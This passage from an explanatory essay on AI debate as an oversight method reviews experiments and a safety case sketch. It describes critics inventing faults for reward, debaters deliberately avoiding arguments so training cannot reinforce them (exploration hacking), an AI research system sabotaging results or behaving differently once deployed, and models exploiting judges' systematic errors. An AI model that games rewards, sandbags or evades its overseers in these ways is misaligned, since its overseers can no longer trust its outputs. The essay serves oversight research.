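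They suggest penalising a critic heavily if the claimant can show that its criticism is spurious, which amounts to Moore and Repullo's fine for a false challenge. The penalty works only if somebody can recognise a spurious criticism. In DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system that writes mathematical proofs, Zhihong Shao and co-authors use one model to criticise a proof and another to check whether the faults the first one names are real. Without the second check, the critic could earn its reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing faults to justify it.

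This is a working version of the challenge and counter-claim stages for mathematics. Unlike in debate, a separate checker answers the challenge instead of the claimant. The checker doesn't gain from defending the proof, but it may miss the same errors as the critic if the two come from similar models.

One more test by Kenton and colleagues helps to locate the weak stage. They held the claimant fixed and trained the critic with the correct answers. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. On these problems, the critic could often tell that an answer was wrong, and the harder part was getting the judge to agree. (This doesn't rule out obfuscated arguments, since the critic didn't have to find the faulty step.)

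### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debaters were cycling through strategies, as Irving and colleagues feared, by having each debater play slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Win rates alone can't reveal cycling because they may stay level while both sides keep changing. Both sides improved at first, then seemed to settle after about 40% of training, with no clear sign of cycling.

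This suggests that neither side could gain much from the kinds of change that training was still making. An equilibrium also requires that neither side could gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that never came up in training.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by sampling several arguments and keeping the most successful one. A round of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues found that using critics they had not trained worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse. These results may not conflict, because the experiments used different models and sampling can find only behaviour that a model already shows fairly often. Whether the critic needs training matters because the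 theory relies on a challenger who adapts to whatever the claimant tries.

A trial of prover-estimator debate was much less successful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on the QuALITY stories, starting with a one-billion-parameter model. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Models three and eight times as large did not learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

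Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, so the experiment can't show what behaviour the payoffs would have produced. Its opponent learned from an outside model's answers about the subclaims, not from the protocol's payoffs. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were too shallow to produce obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle. The trial shows that the protocol is hard to run with small models, but it leaves the theory largely untested.

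### What a safety case would have to assume

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI system that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper, and the operators reset the datacentre. The worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results.

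One assumption is that training explores enough strategies. A system might deliberately avoid certain arguments during training so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, two debaters could both leave out an objection they don't want people to learn about. Their win rates would look stable, and training would seem finished. The buyers who always lied in the laboratory also missed a better strategy, but they did so because they were pessimistic, not because they meant to avoid it.

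In one of several checks the sketch suggests, the developer freezes the claimant and continues to train its opponent. If the claimant's rewards don't fall, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. This check is weaker if the opponent is a copy that also holds back. Buhl and her colleagues say they don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind.

The case also assumes that the human input is sound. Training can average out random human mistakes, but it will teach debaters to exploit systematic ones. A model would usually stand in for the human judges, so the developer has to show that people judge the final claims well and that the model judges as they would. The critics who won through length and emphasis exploited the kind of systematic error that the developer must rule out. Buhl and her colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case.

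The third assumption is that training continues after the company starts using the system. Otherwise, the system could behave well in training and differently at work. Debates would go on checking its answers and actions, and the developer would update it regularly. Suppose one bad decision can cost at most *m*, and the system makes *k* decisions between updates. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most some constant times

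*m* × *k* × √*T*.

Making a hundred times as many decisions then raises the limit on the total loss only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. The guarantee is useful only if *m* and *k* are small. A single mistake could cause a disaster before the next update, so the sketch confines the system to an isolated datacentre.

The sketch proposes holding several debates on the finished paper and accepting it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five would be about 0.03%. But a paper that exploits a blind spot in the judge would probably pass all five.

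### Near-perfect reliability or a significant gain

Researchers disagree about what experiments on debate should aim for. The OpenAI team chose its 90% target because it wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and because checking a target takes less time than making a statistical comparison. Barnes still preferred this approach in 2025, favouring a few demanding debates with well-trained judges who engage deeply and get the right answer nearly every time. Experimenters need many participants to show a significant gain over a baseline, which pushes them towards short, cheap debates.

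Detecting a small improvement in accuracy takes far more judgements than showing that accuracy is high. If judges get 29 debates in a row right, the experimenters can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, they need about 1,250 judgements in each group. Short debates are also the least likely to contain an obfuscated argument, which takes many steps to build. An experiment using debates of three 100-word turns could find a significant gain without producing any obfuscated arguments, the problem that stopped the OpenAI team.

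Baselines are still necessary for some purposes. GPT-5.2 passed the 90% target in the trials by Carro and colleagues, but it was already right 85% of the time before it read the debates, so reaching the target is weak evidence that debate helped. Kenton and colleagues had to compare training with and without a critic to show that a critic slows reward hacking. A modest gain may be valuable in training, since even a small advantage for the truth can be enough to reward honest answers.

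A safety case needs the absolute figure, because the developer has to put a limit on how often the system is wrong. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* proposes an intermediate standard, in which judges may leave a debate undecided as long as they are right when they are confident. The human judges of 2023 were confident but wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, and a system trained to win would have an incentive to steer its debates towards such cases.
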